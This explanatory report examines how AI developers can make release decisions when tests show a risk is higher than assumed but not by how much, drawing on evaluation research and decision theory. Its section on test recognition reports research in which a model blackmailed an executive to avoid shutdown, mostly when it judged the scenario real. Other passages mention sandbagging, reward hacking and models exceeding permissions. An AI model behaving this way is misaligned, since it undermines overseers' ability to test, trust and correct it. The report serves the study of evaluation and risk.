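# Making AI safety decisions when the evidence gives the direction of a risk but not its size

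## What a directional finding is, and the example used throughout

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, and the results help them decide whether to release a model, to whom and with what protections. The decision usually starts from an assumption about how large the risk is. A test or an incident may then show that the assumption was too low, but nobody can work out by how much.

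Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran into this problem in 2026. In February it rated the chemical and biological weapons risk from its models as "very low". It then discovered that, for eleven months, the filters that block help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) puts the number of people with this access at roughly 50,000. Staff read 92 transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. But the company also concluded that other gaps of the same kind were more likely than it had thought, and in August it corrected the February rating to "low". The new rating puts the February risk higher than Anthropic had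 thought, but doesn't specify whether it was twice as high or fifty times as high.

A *directional finding* is evidence that a quantity is above or below a stated reference value, without a reliable estimate of how far. The *reference value* is the figure or earlier model to which the risk is compared. Directional findings are common in AI testing, partly because testers are more likely to miss an ability a model has than to see one it lacks.

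### Evaluations, capability and risk

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of what people can do with its help. To test whether a chatbot could help a novice make a biological weapon, an evaluator might ask it a fixed set of laboratory questions and grade the answers. Or she might run what researchers call an uplift study, giving the model to one of two groups of people and comparing how long each group takes to draw up a plan. Nobody carries out an attack in either test, so CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes many of the measures in use as imperfect proxies for the actual risk.

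The graded questions measure *capability*, meaning what the model can do. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Older safety fields put numbers on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation rule that failures which prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Evaluation results "alone cannot express risk", according to the same paper. To turn a test score into a risk figure, someone also has to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, what would stop them, and how much damage a success would do.

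A model's capability and good behaviour can also push risk in opposite directions. In April 2026 Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had offered only to a limited set of customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) splits the risk that the model itself acts harmfully into two parts: the chance that it attempts a harmful action, and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite the company's monitoring and security. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview riskier than any of its earlier models, even though it appeared to be the best-aligned model the company had released, meaning the one that most reliably behaved as intended. A developer who looked only at behaviour would have wrongly concluded that risk had fallen. Anthropic's judgement reflected the model's much greater skill at software engineering and cybersecurity, which made it better at working around restrictions,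 and the greater autonomy people gave it.

A *frontier safety policy* is a developer's published account of how it will test its most capable models and what it will do as they become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such a policy; Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a recent example. Most of these policies set *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. A developer might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen needs filters before anyone outside the company can use it.

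A developer can write a threshold of this kind without naming a probability, because the threshold uses capability as a stand-in for risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework a score of 0% on the criterion that a company should state the risk it tolerates as a severity multiplied by a probability. The framework described severe harm (thousands of people killed or injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars) but gave no probability for it.

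### Four kinds of evidence

The more precise the evidence about a risk is, the more a developer can do with it. The most precise kind is a *point estimate*, a single figure such as "the yearly probability of a severe incident is 1%".

A *range* has a low end and a high end. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives one for the risk from new kinds of biological weapon. It multiplies the rough chances that a well-resourced group tries to make such a weapon, that the group succeeds, and that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a commentary on that document, gives the high end as 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year, with other estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. If both figures refer to a decade, the high end is 400 times the low end. Zvi would put the risk above even the high end, so a range this wide can still be disputed.

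A *bound on one side* sets only a minimum or a maximum. If we know only that a probability is at least 0.2%, it could be anything from 0.2% to 100%. Testing naturally produces such bounds. When testers get a model to complete a dangerous task, they establish a minimum level of ability, and more effort or better tools might bring out more.

The least precise kind is a *bare comparison*, which ranks one risk against another without giving a figure for either. Anthropic's overall verdict on Mythos Preview was that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". Someone who does not know how risky the previous models were cannot tell from this comparison how risky the new one is. A figure for the earlier model would turn the comparison into a lower bound. If the earlier model's risk was 0.2%, the new model's risk is above 0.2%. The comparison also depends on the baseline the developer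 chooses, since the same risk can be higher than one baseline and lower than another. Ziosi and colleagues found companies using human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models.

A directional finding is either a one-sided bound or a bare comparison. Neither form in itself means the reporting was sloppy. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows risk estimates in several formats, from a single word such as "moderate" to a grid that pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros.

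A rating can also change without a directional finding. In the same August report, Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that its models themselves take harmful actions, from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, the company said that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. With the contractor platforms, by contrast, Anthropic had learned that its old estimate was too low, although the published wording changed in the same way in both cases.

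### Expected value

The standard way to choose between risky options is to pick the one with the highest *expected value*. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a lottery ticket costs £8 and pays £100 if it wins. With a 10% chance of winning, the expected payment is £10, so the buyer gains £2 on average. Now suppose the buyer knows only that the chance is higher than 5%. The break-even point is 8%, and at 6% the buyer would lose £2 on average. The buyer cannot tell whether to buy the ticket, because "higher than 5%" is not precise enough to calculate the average gain or loss.

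Risk assessment uses the same arithmetic. Zvi quotes Anthropic as saying that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars or more. That figure comes from multiplying 1% by a loss in the tens of trillions, so halving the probability would halve the expected damage. If the evidence showed only that the probability was "more than we assumed", we would have no number to multiply by the loss.

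### The release example

This report compares decision procedures by applying them to the same invented case. All its numbers are made up and are not estimates for a real model.

A developer has finished a new model and has three options. It can release the model openly, with no restrictions on use. It can release the model with safeguards, such as filters and checks on who gets access. Or it can hold the model back, as Anthropic did when it paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 to let safety and security measures catch up, a step that Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported. Let *p* be the yearly probability of a severe incident. In arbitrary units of value per year, the options are worth:

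- open release: 10 − 1000*p*
- release with safeguards: 7 − 200*p*
- holding: 0

Open release brings a benefit of 10, and a severe incident does 1000 in harm. Safeguards lower the benefit to 7 because they turn away some legitimate users, and they limit the harm from an incident to 200. The expected value would be the same if safeguards instead prevented four out of five incidents and left the harm from the fifth at 1000. Holding the model back brings neither benefit nor harm. This is a simplification, because a developer can still use the model internally, and Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview dealt mainly with such use.

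A *switching point* is a level of risk at which the best option changes. To find the one between open release and release with safeguards, set their values equal:

10 − 1000*p* = 7 − 200*p*, so 3 = 800*p*, and *p* = 0.00375, or 0.375%.

Between release with safeguards and holding:

7 − 200*p* = 0, so *p* = 0.035, or 3.5%.

| Yearly probability *p* | Open release | Release with safeguards | Holding | Best option |
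|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 6.8 | 0 | Open release |
| 0.375% | 6.25 | 6.25 | 0 | Tie between the two releases |
| 1% | 0 | 5 | 0 | Release with safeguards |
| 3.5% | −25 | 0 | 0 | Tie between safeguards and holding |
| 5% | −40 | −3 | 0 | Holding |

Open release and holding are worth the same when *p* is 1%. This doesn't affect the choice if safeguards are available, because release with safeguards is worth 5 at that value of *p* and beats both. For a developer with no workable safeguards, 1% would be the only value of *p* at which the best choice changes.

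Suppose the developer had assumed that *p* was 0.2%. Open release would then be worth 8 and release with safeguards 6.6, so the developer planned to release openly. A test then shows that *p* is above 0.2%, but not by how much. If *p* is actually 0.3%, open release is still the best option. At 1% the developer should add safeguards, and at 5% it should not release at all. Any of the three options could therefore be the best one, even though every other number in the example is known.

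In practice the values and damages are uncertain too, and errors in them shift the switching points. If the damage from an incident under open release were 2000 instead of 1000, safeguards would become the better choice at an incident probability of about 0.167% instead of 0.375%. The example holds values and damages fixed so that only the probability of an incident is in doubt.

### What makes a procedure sound

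Here, a decision procedure is *sound* if it does not rely on a magnitude that the evidence lacks, or if it states any magnitude it adds.

Suppose the developer, having learned that *p* is above 0.2%, chooses release with safeguards because the risk "is probably about 1% now". The choice depends on the 1% figure, which did not come from the test. The reasoning becomes sound once the developer writes down that it assumes *p* is between 0.375% and 3.5%, and why. The assumption may still be wrong, but a reviewer can now see it and argue with it. Without that disclosure, a number tends to look better founded than it is. Ziosi and colleagues point to this hazard in risk scores generally, which can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

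They also leave open which decision methods suit the release of frontier models when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to measure. Cost-benefit analysis, the method closest to expected value, works poorly under these conditions in their view, and the alternatives remain largely untested on frontier AI.

Soundness is a minimum requirement. A developer that held back every model, whatever its tests showed, would pass because it relied on no value of *p*, and so would a developer that decided by tossing a coin. It therefore also matters whether a procedure responds to the finding and how much value it gives up. For example, if *p* really were 0.2%, the developer that always holds models back would forgo 8 units a year.

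## Why AI evaluations show the direction of an error but not its size

In the release example, a test shows that *p* is above 0.2% but not how far above. Real tests have the same limitation for several reasons. Testers may not draw out everything a model can do, or the test may be too easy for the best models. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. Nobody has a reliable way to convert a test score into an amount of harm. Testers can often tell whether such a problem makes a result too high or too low, but rarely by how much.

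### Weak elicitation

*Elicitation* is the effort to draw out a model's full ability in a test. Much of this work is choosing and adjusting the *harness*, the software that passes a task to the model, lets it use tools and keeps track of what it has done. A model in a bad harness can fail a task it would pass in a good one.

The effect can be large. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the foundation that runs the benchmark recorded 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness, and 99.9% with a different setup called a Provider Adapter. The model was already at maximum reasoning effort when it got the lower score, so the testers could not have closed the gap by raising that setting.

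A tester who had used only the standard harness would have known that Astra could score at least 62.7%, but not whether a better setup would add two points or 37. A capability score is therefore a lower bound, and it can be far below what the model can do even when competent people run the test.

Testers also have less time to work with a model than the people who might misuse it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents. Staff first try the model on a small practice set of tasks, pick a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then they run the model six times on each task in a larger set. This typically takes at least one to two weeks. Someone who wants to misuse a released model can keep improving the harness for as long as the model stays available.

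The lower bound holds only if the successes are real. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the grading (reward hacking), which makes the score too high. METR checks its runs for such cases using language models, keyword searches and human reviewers, and rescores the ones it finds.

### Saturation and the Mythos Preview time horizon

A test is *saturated* when models score so high that it can no longer measure improvement. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. A later model could be slightly or vastly better than Astra at finding software exploits, and its ExploitBench score would be the same either way.

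The best-documented case involves METR's *time horizon*, which expresses a model's ability as a length of task. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its software tasks and records how long they take. It runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Task length measures how hard a task is for people, and a model often finishes the task several times faster than a person would.

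The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take people eight hours, and a model passes 80% of them. If *b* is 2, the formula puts *h* at 16 hours. If *b* is 1, it puts *h* at 32 hours. Testers would need longer tasks, ones the model often fails, to tell which is right.

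In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were 16 hours or longer. One broken or unusually easy task can therefore shift the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable.

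Intervals were already wide for earlier models. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and attributes the width to near-saturation. These intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty. METR produces them by bootstrapping, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of its existing tasks. Resampling cannot show how a model would do on 100-hour tasks if the suite contains none.

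The human times are uncertain too. In January 2026, METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between one person and another, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 16-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. The doubling time, or how long the best horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The evidence that models are improving, and roughly how fast, is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one model's horizon.

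The Mythos Preview figure may also understate the time horizon of the model that customers received. METR tested a version from February or March, and the launch version came out on 7 April. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a statistician's analysis, notes that Britain's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests. The analysis uses the launch version's score on a general capability index to predict a horizon of 40.3 hours. METR's tasks were too short to check this prediction.

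The same difficulty arose with the next model. In June METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but the success rate did not provide one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR still judged it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on seeing the model misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success, and on a little information from Anthropic, which suggested that progress was roughly on trend.

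METR then built tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) uses them to help evaluate public models. The longer tasks extended the range of horizons METR could measure. But subtracting Mythos Preview's 16 hours from a newer model's horizon on these tasks would not measure the progress between the two models, because the figures would come from different tasks and the 16 hours was only a minimum.

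The November update also covered work that calls for judgement, and models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Recent models such as Opus 5.5 rate "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Those grades show that models improved but not by how much, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The harder tasks therefore extended METR's scale for work that a computer can check, but gave it mostly comparisons for work that calls for judgement.

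### Test recognition

An AI model, unlike a bridge, can recognise a test and act differently because of it. If it behaves better when it thinks someone is checking, testers will observe a lower rate of misbehaviour than occurs in ordinary use.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 behaved differently when it said it was being tested. They gave the model the job of handling email at an invented company. It learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair, which gave it a motive and the means for blackmail. In one version, they asked the model to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being evaluated.

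If those two rates are accurate and a model recognises half of a test's scenarios as tests, testers would observe blackmail in about 31% of runs. If it recognises 90% of them, they would observe about 11%. Both figures are below 55.1%, and testers can't correct for the difference unless they know how often the model recognised the test.

The experiment does not prove that the belief caused the behaviour, since the researchers did not assign beliefs at random. Anthropic's researchers later came closer to a causal test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising an evaluation, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

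Recognising a test could also make the observed rate of misbehaviour too high, because a model that takes a melodramatic scenario for fiction may play the villain. So the claim that test results understate misbehaviour is an assumption about the model that needs some support in each case. For example, OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task go beyond what they have permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. Astra may well be better behaved, but if it also recognised the test more often than Sol did, the true improvement is smaller than 48 points.

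Models can hide ability as well as bad behaviour, by deliberately doing worse on a test than they could. Researchers call this *sandbagging*. Like weak elicitation, it makes capability scores too low, but better harnesses won't fix it because the model isn't trying to do well.

### From test scores to harm

Even if a test avoided all these problems and gave an exact score, a developer would still have to work out what that score meant for the probability of a severe incident.

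Equal steps on a scale may not be equal steps in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues more generally that AI capability has no scale like degrees Celsius, on which each unit is the same amount. Benchmarks may rank models correctly while badly distorting the distances between them.

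There is another gap between how models do on tests and how they do in ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, although two were at the top of Epoch's own capability index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from benchmarks with those recorded inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the benchmark figures 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap comes from comparing different kinds of task, and Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations. Even so, a difference that large is a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of what a model does in the world.

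For misuse, the closest thing to a direct measurement is an uplift study. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define the uplift ratio as

*U* = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

where the people without AI can still use search engines and other ordinary tools. A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference. They recommend also testing the AI alone, to see whether the person contributes anything or merely passes on the model's answer. Their review found that existing studies by AI companies had too few participants, lacked control groups or used methods too different to compare.

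Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues ran a more careful trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 novices in the summer of 2025 and randomly assigned them to a group that could use language models or a group that had only the internet. Participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

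This interval includes 1, so the trial did not settle whether the models helped. But the whole interval lies below a fivefold uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety. The trial therefore limited the size of the effect better than it established its direction, which is the reverse of the usual situation.

Suppose the developer in the release example had assumed that *p* was 0.2%, and that *p* rises in proportion to the chance that a novice succeeds in the laboratory. Applying the trial's interval would then give a *p* between about 0.15% and 0.52%. That range includes 0.375%, the switching point between open release and release with safeguards, so the developer could not use the trial to choose between them.

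The result also depends heavily on the assumption of proportionality. That assumption leaves out the other estimates that a risk figure needs, and it implies that someone who finishes a set of laboratory exercises could carry out an attack. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and better ones have appeared since. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting uplift for new models from their scores. That would be cheaper than running a new trial for each model, but it needs many more trials of this quality than anyone has run.

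### When the direction itself is wrong

So far the direction has mostly been reliable, but statisticians have shown that it can also be wrong, most often when the effect is small and the measurement is noisy. In *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014), Andrew Gelman and John Carlin distinguish two errors that can occur in a statistically significant result: a *Type S* (sign) error, where the estimate has the wrong direction, and a *Type M* (magnitude) error, where the estimate has the wrong size, usually because it is too large.

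One example is a published claim that attractive parents have more daughters. In the survey data, 56% of the most attractive parents' children were girls, compared with 48% of other parents' children. This difference of 8 percentage points was statistically significant, with a standard error of about 3.3 points. But studies of far larger populations had found that the proportion of girls typically varies by less than one percentage point between groups.

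If the true difference was 0.1 points and the standard error was 3.3, an estimate would count as significant only if it was at least about 6.5 points above or below zero. Any significant result would be at least 65 times too large, and about 77 times too large on average. It would also have the wrong sign 46% of the time, because random error can produce −6.5 almost as easily as +6.5. If the true difference was a full point, significant results would still have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be about eight times too large on average. The survey was too small to provide useful evidence about a difference of that size, in either direction.

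Developers in a 2025 METR trial were wrong about the direction of AI's effect on their speed. The trial included 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. METR found that they took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

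Gelman and Carlin's method also applies to METR's measurement. The interval implies a standard error of roughly 9 percentage points, so only a slowdown or speed-up of at least about 18 points would have reached significance. If AI actually slowed these developers down by 10%, a significant result would almost never have the wrong sign, but on average it would be more than twice the true effect. If the true slowdown was only 3%, a significant result would have the wrong sign nearly a fifth of the time. The trial gives good evidence that the developers overestimated how much AI was helping them. The evidence that AI slowed them down is weaker, and the 19% estimate may well be too high.

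METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helps a lot with those tasks, so the measured speed-up is likely to be too small. METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more than it had a year earlier, but that its data provided little evidence of how much more.

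### The fourfold productivity claim

Developers' impressions matter for safety because AI companies use them as evidence. In its assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a staff survey in which employees estimated a roughly fourfold productivity gain from the model. Such a gain bears on how much AI could speed up its own development, which many researchers consider one of the most serious sources of risk.

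*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, disputes the claim in detail. It accepts that the model helped but questions what "four times" meant and whether the figure was close to correct.

The essay distinguishes four meanings of a productivity gain. The first is how much faster the staff would have to work, without AI, for the company to be equally well off. A company with a fourfold gain in this sense would be just as well off if it gave up AI and every employee did four hours of work in one. The second is how many more employees the company would need, and extra people are worth less than faster ones because they have to coordinate. The third is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, which can be large even if much of that work had little value and people did it only because AI made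 it easy. The fourth is the share of the work that AI does, such as the fraction of code it writes, which is hard to convert into the other three.

The author's best guess for the first meaning was about 1.55 times, with low confidence, and he thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. The essay also gives a rough formula for what such a gain would do to the overall speed of AI progress. If staff work *L* times faster and computing power for experiments stays the same, then

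speed of AI progress = (2/3) × *L*^0.55 + 1/3

The exponent is below 1 because research also needs experiments, which faster staff cannot speed up. The final third is progress from using more computing power to train models. Progress goes about 1.75 times as fast when *L* is 4 and about 1.2 times as fast when *L* is 1.55.

The author also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With *L* at 4, these give a range from about 1.3 to 2.1. So even if everyone agreed that the figure was exactly four, it would be unclear whether AI progress had doubled, which was Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic thought a doubling would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times the gain it observed. Under the formula, it would take about a 5.3-fold gain. Both sides accepted the direction of the effect but differed greatly about its size and what would follow from it.

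METR's trial suggests a reason to doubt self-reports, but its results can't be used to correct them. In 2025 the developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were working at about 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's figure of four by 1.5 would give 2.7, but there is no good reason to think the same factor holds for different people using a much stronger model. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers in 2026, who reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, but METR gives reasons to be sceptical of the magnitude.

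The Redwood essay asks for less than a perfect measurement. Anthropic could publish the survey question, say how long people spent answering it, and define the kind of gain it meant. It could also ask employees who understand the definitions, or let an outside group conduct the interviews. Later in the year, Anthropic gave METR much more access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) nevertheless reports that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted allowed several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

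### Biases that push in opposite directions

A tester may know that weak elicitation makes a score too low and also suspect that some test questions leaked into the model's training data, which would make the score too high. The tester can know the direction of each bias and still not know whether the score is too high or too low overall.

Suppose a model scores 60% on a set of biology questions. Let *e* be the points it lost through weak elicitation and *c* the points it gained from leaked questions. Its true score is then

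60 + *e* − *c*

Neither *e* nor *c* can be negative, but either could be larger. Without more information, we can't tell whether the true score is above or below 60.

Now suppose the testers write fresh questions of the same difficulty and find that the leak raised the score by at most 4 points. The true score must be at least 56%, however weak the elicitation was. If the developer's threshold is 50%, the testers know that the model is above it. They still don't know whether the model is above 60%, but they could establish that it is by showing that better elicitation adds more than 4 points or that the leak added nothing. A limit on one bias is enough when the threshold is far enough from the measured score.

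METR's time horizons have two opposing biases. The people who do METR's tasks usually lack the background knowledge of someone who works on a project every day, so they take longer, which makes the horizons too long. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, which makes the horizons too short. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. Only the second bias has been estimated, so the direction of the total error is unknown. ErnestScribbler also suspects that METR may have used stronger professionals on its harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data to check.

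### Checks before acting on a directional finding

A developer that wants to act on a directional finding should first be able to answer a few questions about it.

- What is the reference value, and does the finding measure the same quantity? A gain in staff productivity, for example, is different from a gain in the speed of AI progress.
- Did the testers use the version of the model that the company plans to release, in a harness at least as good as one its users could build?
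- Which biases could push the result the other way, and has anyone put a limit on the largest of them?
- If the true difference were small, how often would a test this noisy give the wrong sign? A finding that someone picked out because it was striking needs more suspicion here.
- Did anyone measure the outcome, or did people report their impressions of it?
- Do the models come out in the same order on a second test, built differently and hard enough that none of them scores close to 100%?

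## When the direction alone settles the choice

A directional finding that a developer has checked and trusts settles the choice if the same option is best for every value of *p* the finding leaves possible. In the release example, the switching points are 0.375% and 3.5%. Open release is best when *p* is below 0.375%, release with safeguards is best between the two points, and holding is best above 3.5%. If all the possible values fall within one of these ranges, the developer can choose the best option for that range without measuring *p* more precisely. If they fall in two or three of the ranges, knowing the direction is not enough to choose.

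### Which options a finding eliminates

The developer that assumed a *p* of 0.2% was planning an open release. A finding that *p* is lower confirms the plan, because the advantage of open release over release with safeguards is 3 − 800*p*, which is more than 1.4 at every value below 0.2%. If the finding is that *p* is higher, any of the three options could still be best, as before.

A developer that assumed *p* was 1% would have planned to release with safeguards. If it learns that *p* is higher, it can rule out open release but can't choose between release with safeguards and holding. If it learns that *p* is lower, it can rule out holding, because release with safeguards is then worth more than 5, but it can't tell whether open release would be better still.

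| Assumed value of *p* | Options left if *p* is lower | Options left if *p* is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Open release | All three |
| 1% | Open release, release with safeguards | Release with safeguards, holding |
| 5% | All three | Holding |

The developer can rule out an option in this table if another option *dominates* it, which means doing at least as well under every probability the evidence allows and better under some. For instance, release with safeguards is worth at least 5 units more than open release at every value of *p* above 1%. The developer doesn't have to say how likely each of these values is, because the average advantage is positive however they are weighted. Eliminating dominated options is therefore sound, but it often leaves more than one option. The developer then needs another rule to choose among them, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least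 bad.

In the table, a finding settles the choice only where it confirms what the developer already planned. The same is true whenever a finding compares the risk with the developer's own assumption. "Higher than 0.2%" includes 0.21%, and the option that was best at 0.2% is still best there, so the finding cannot rule it out. (The exception is an assumption that sits exactly on a switching point.)

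To overturn a plan by direction alone, testers have to compare the risk with a value other than the one the developer assumed. If the developer assumed 0.2%, a test showing that *p* was above 0.375% would rule out open release, and a test showing that *p* was above 3.5% would leave holding as the only option. A developer that knows *p* is above 0.375%, and has good grounds from another source for thinking it is below 3.5%, should release with safeguards.

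### Why higher risk does not normally justify less caution

Even when a finding leaves several options open, it limits which way the developer should move. In the release example, learning that *p* is higher than previously thought is never a reason to switch from safeguards to open release.

Economists call the study of such results *monotone comparative statics*. They ask whether the best choice always moves in one direction as some number in the problem rises, for example whether a firm always produces more when demand grows. Donald Topkis, an operations researcher, worked out much of the underlying mathematics in the 1970s. Milgrom and Shannon's *Monotone Comparative Statics* (1994) then gave a necessary and sufficient condition for the best choices to move in one direction.

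The simplest version uses a property called *increasing differences*. Put the options in order of caution: open release, release with safeguards, holding. The options have increasing differences if, for any two of them, the value of the more cautious one minus the value of the less cautious one never falls as *p* rises. In the release example the differences are:

- safeguards minus open release: (7 − 200*p*) − (10 − 1000*p*) = 800*p* − 3
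- holding minus safeguards: 0 − (7 − 200*p*) = 200*p* − 7
- holding minus open release: 0 − (10 − 1000*p*) = 1000*p* − 10

All three grow with *p*, so once the more cautious option of a pair is better, it stays better at every higher level of risk. Each option is therefore best over a single unbroken range of *p*, with the more cautious options best at higher values.

To use this result, a developer only has to know that an increase in *p* does more harm under open release than under release with safeguards, and more harm under release with safeguards than under holding. The developer does not need the figures 10, 7, 1000 and 200.

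The condition in Milgrom and Shannon's theorem is weaker than increasing differences. As risk increases, the advantage of the cautious option may rise and fall, as long as it never becomes negative after becoming positive. Economists call this *single crossing*. Suppose filters work less well against the most skilled attackers, so their advantage shrinks when risk is very high. Higher risk would still not justify removing the filters unless they became worse than having none.

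Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, showed that a considerably weaker condition is enough when comparing only two cases. A developer that updates its risk estimate compares two cases, the risk it assumed and the risk it now faces, but after a directional finding it doesn't know the size of the second. It therefore needs the condition to hold between the assumed risk and every higher value that remains possible.

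### When evidence moves the whole distribution

A developer will usually think several values of *p* are possible, some more likely than others. In the release example, each option gains or loses value in proportion to *p*, so its expected value depends only on the mean of *p*. The developer can therefore compare that mean with the switching points.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) worked out when evidence of higher risk must raise the mean. He used *first-order stochastic dominance*, which compares whole distributions. One distribution dominates another if, for every level, it gives at least as large a chance of exceeding that level, and a larger chance for some. The dominating distribution always has the higher mean.

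Milgrom calls a signal "good news" about a quantity if it moves the distribution upwards in this sense whatever the observer believed beforehand. He proved that a signal is good news exactly when it becomes more likely as the quantity rises. One of his examples is a system with an unknown failure rate. A period without a failure is good news about the system's reliability, because more reliable systems are more likely to go that long without failing. When the quantity is a risk, "good news" is unwelcome because it means the risk is probably higher.

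A fully reliable finding that *p* is above 0.2% meets a slightly weaker form of this condition, because the developer would get that finding if and only if *p* were above 0.2%. The finding cannot lower the mean of *p*, whatever the developer believed before.

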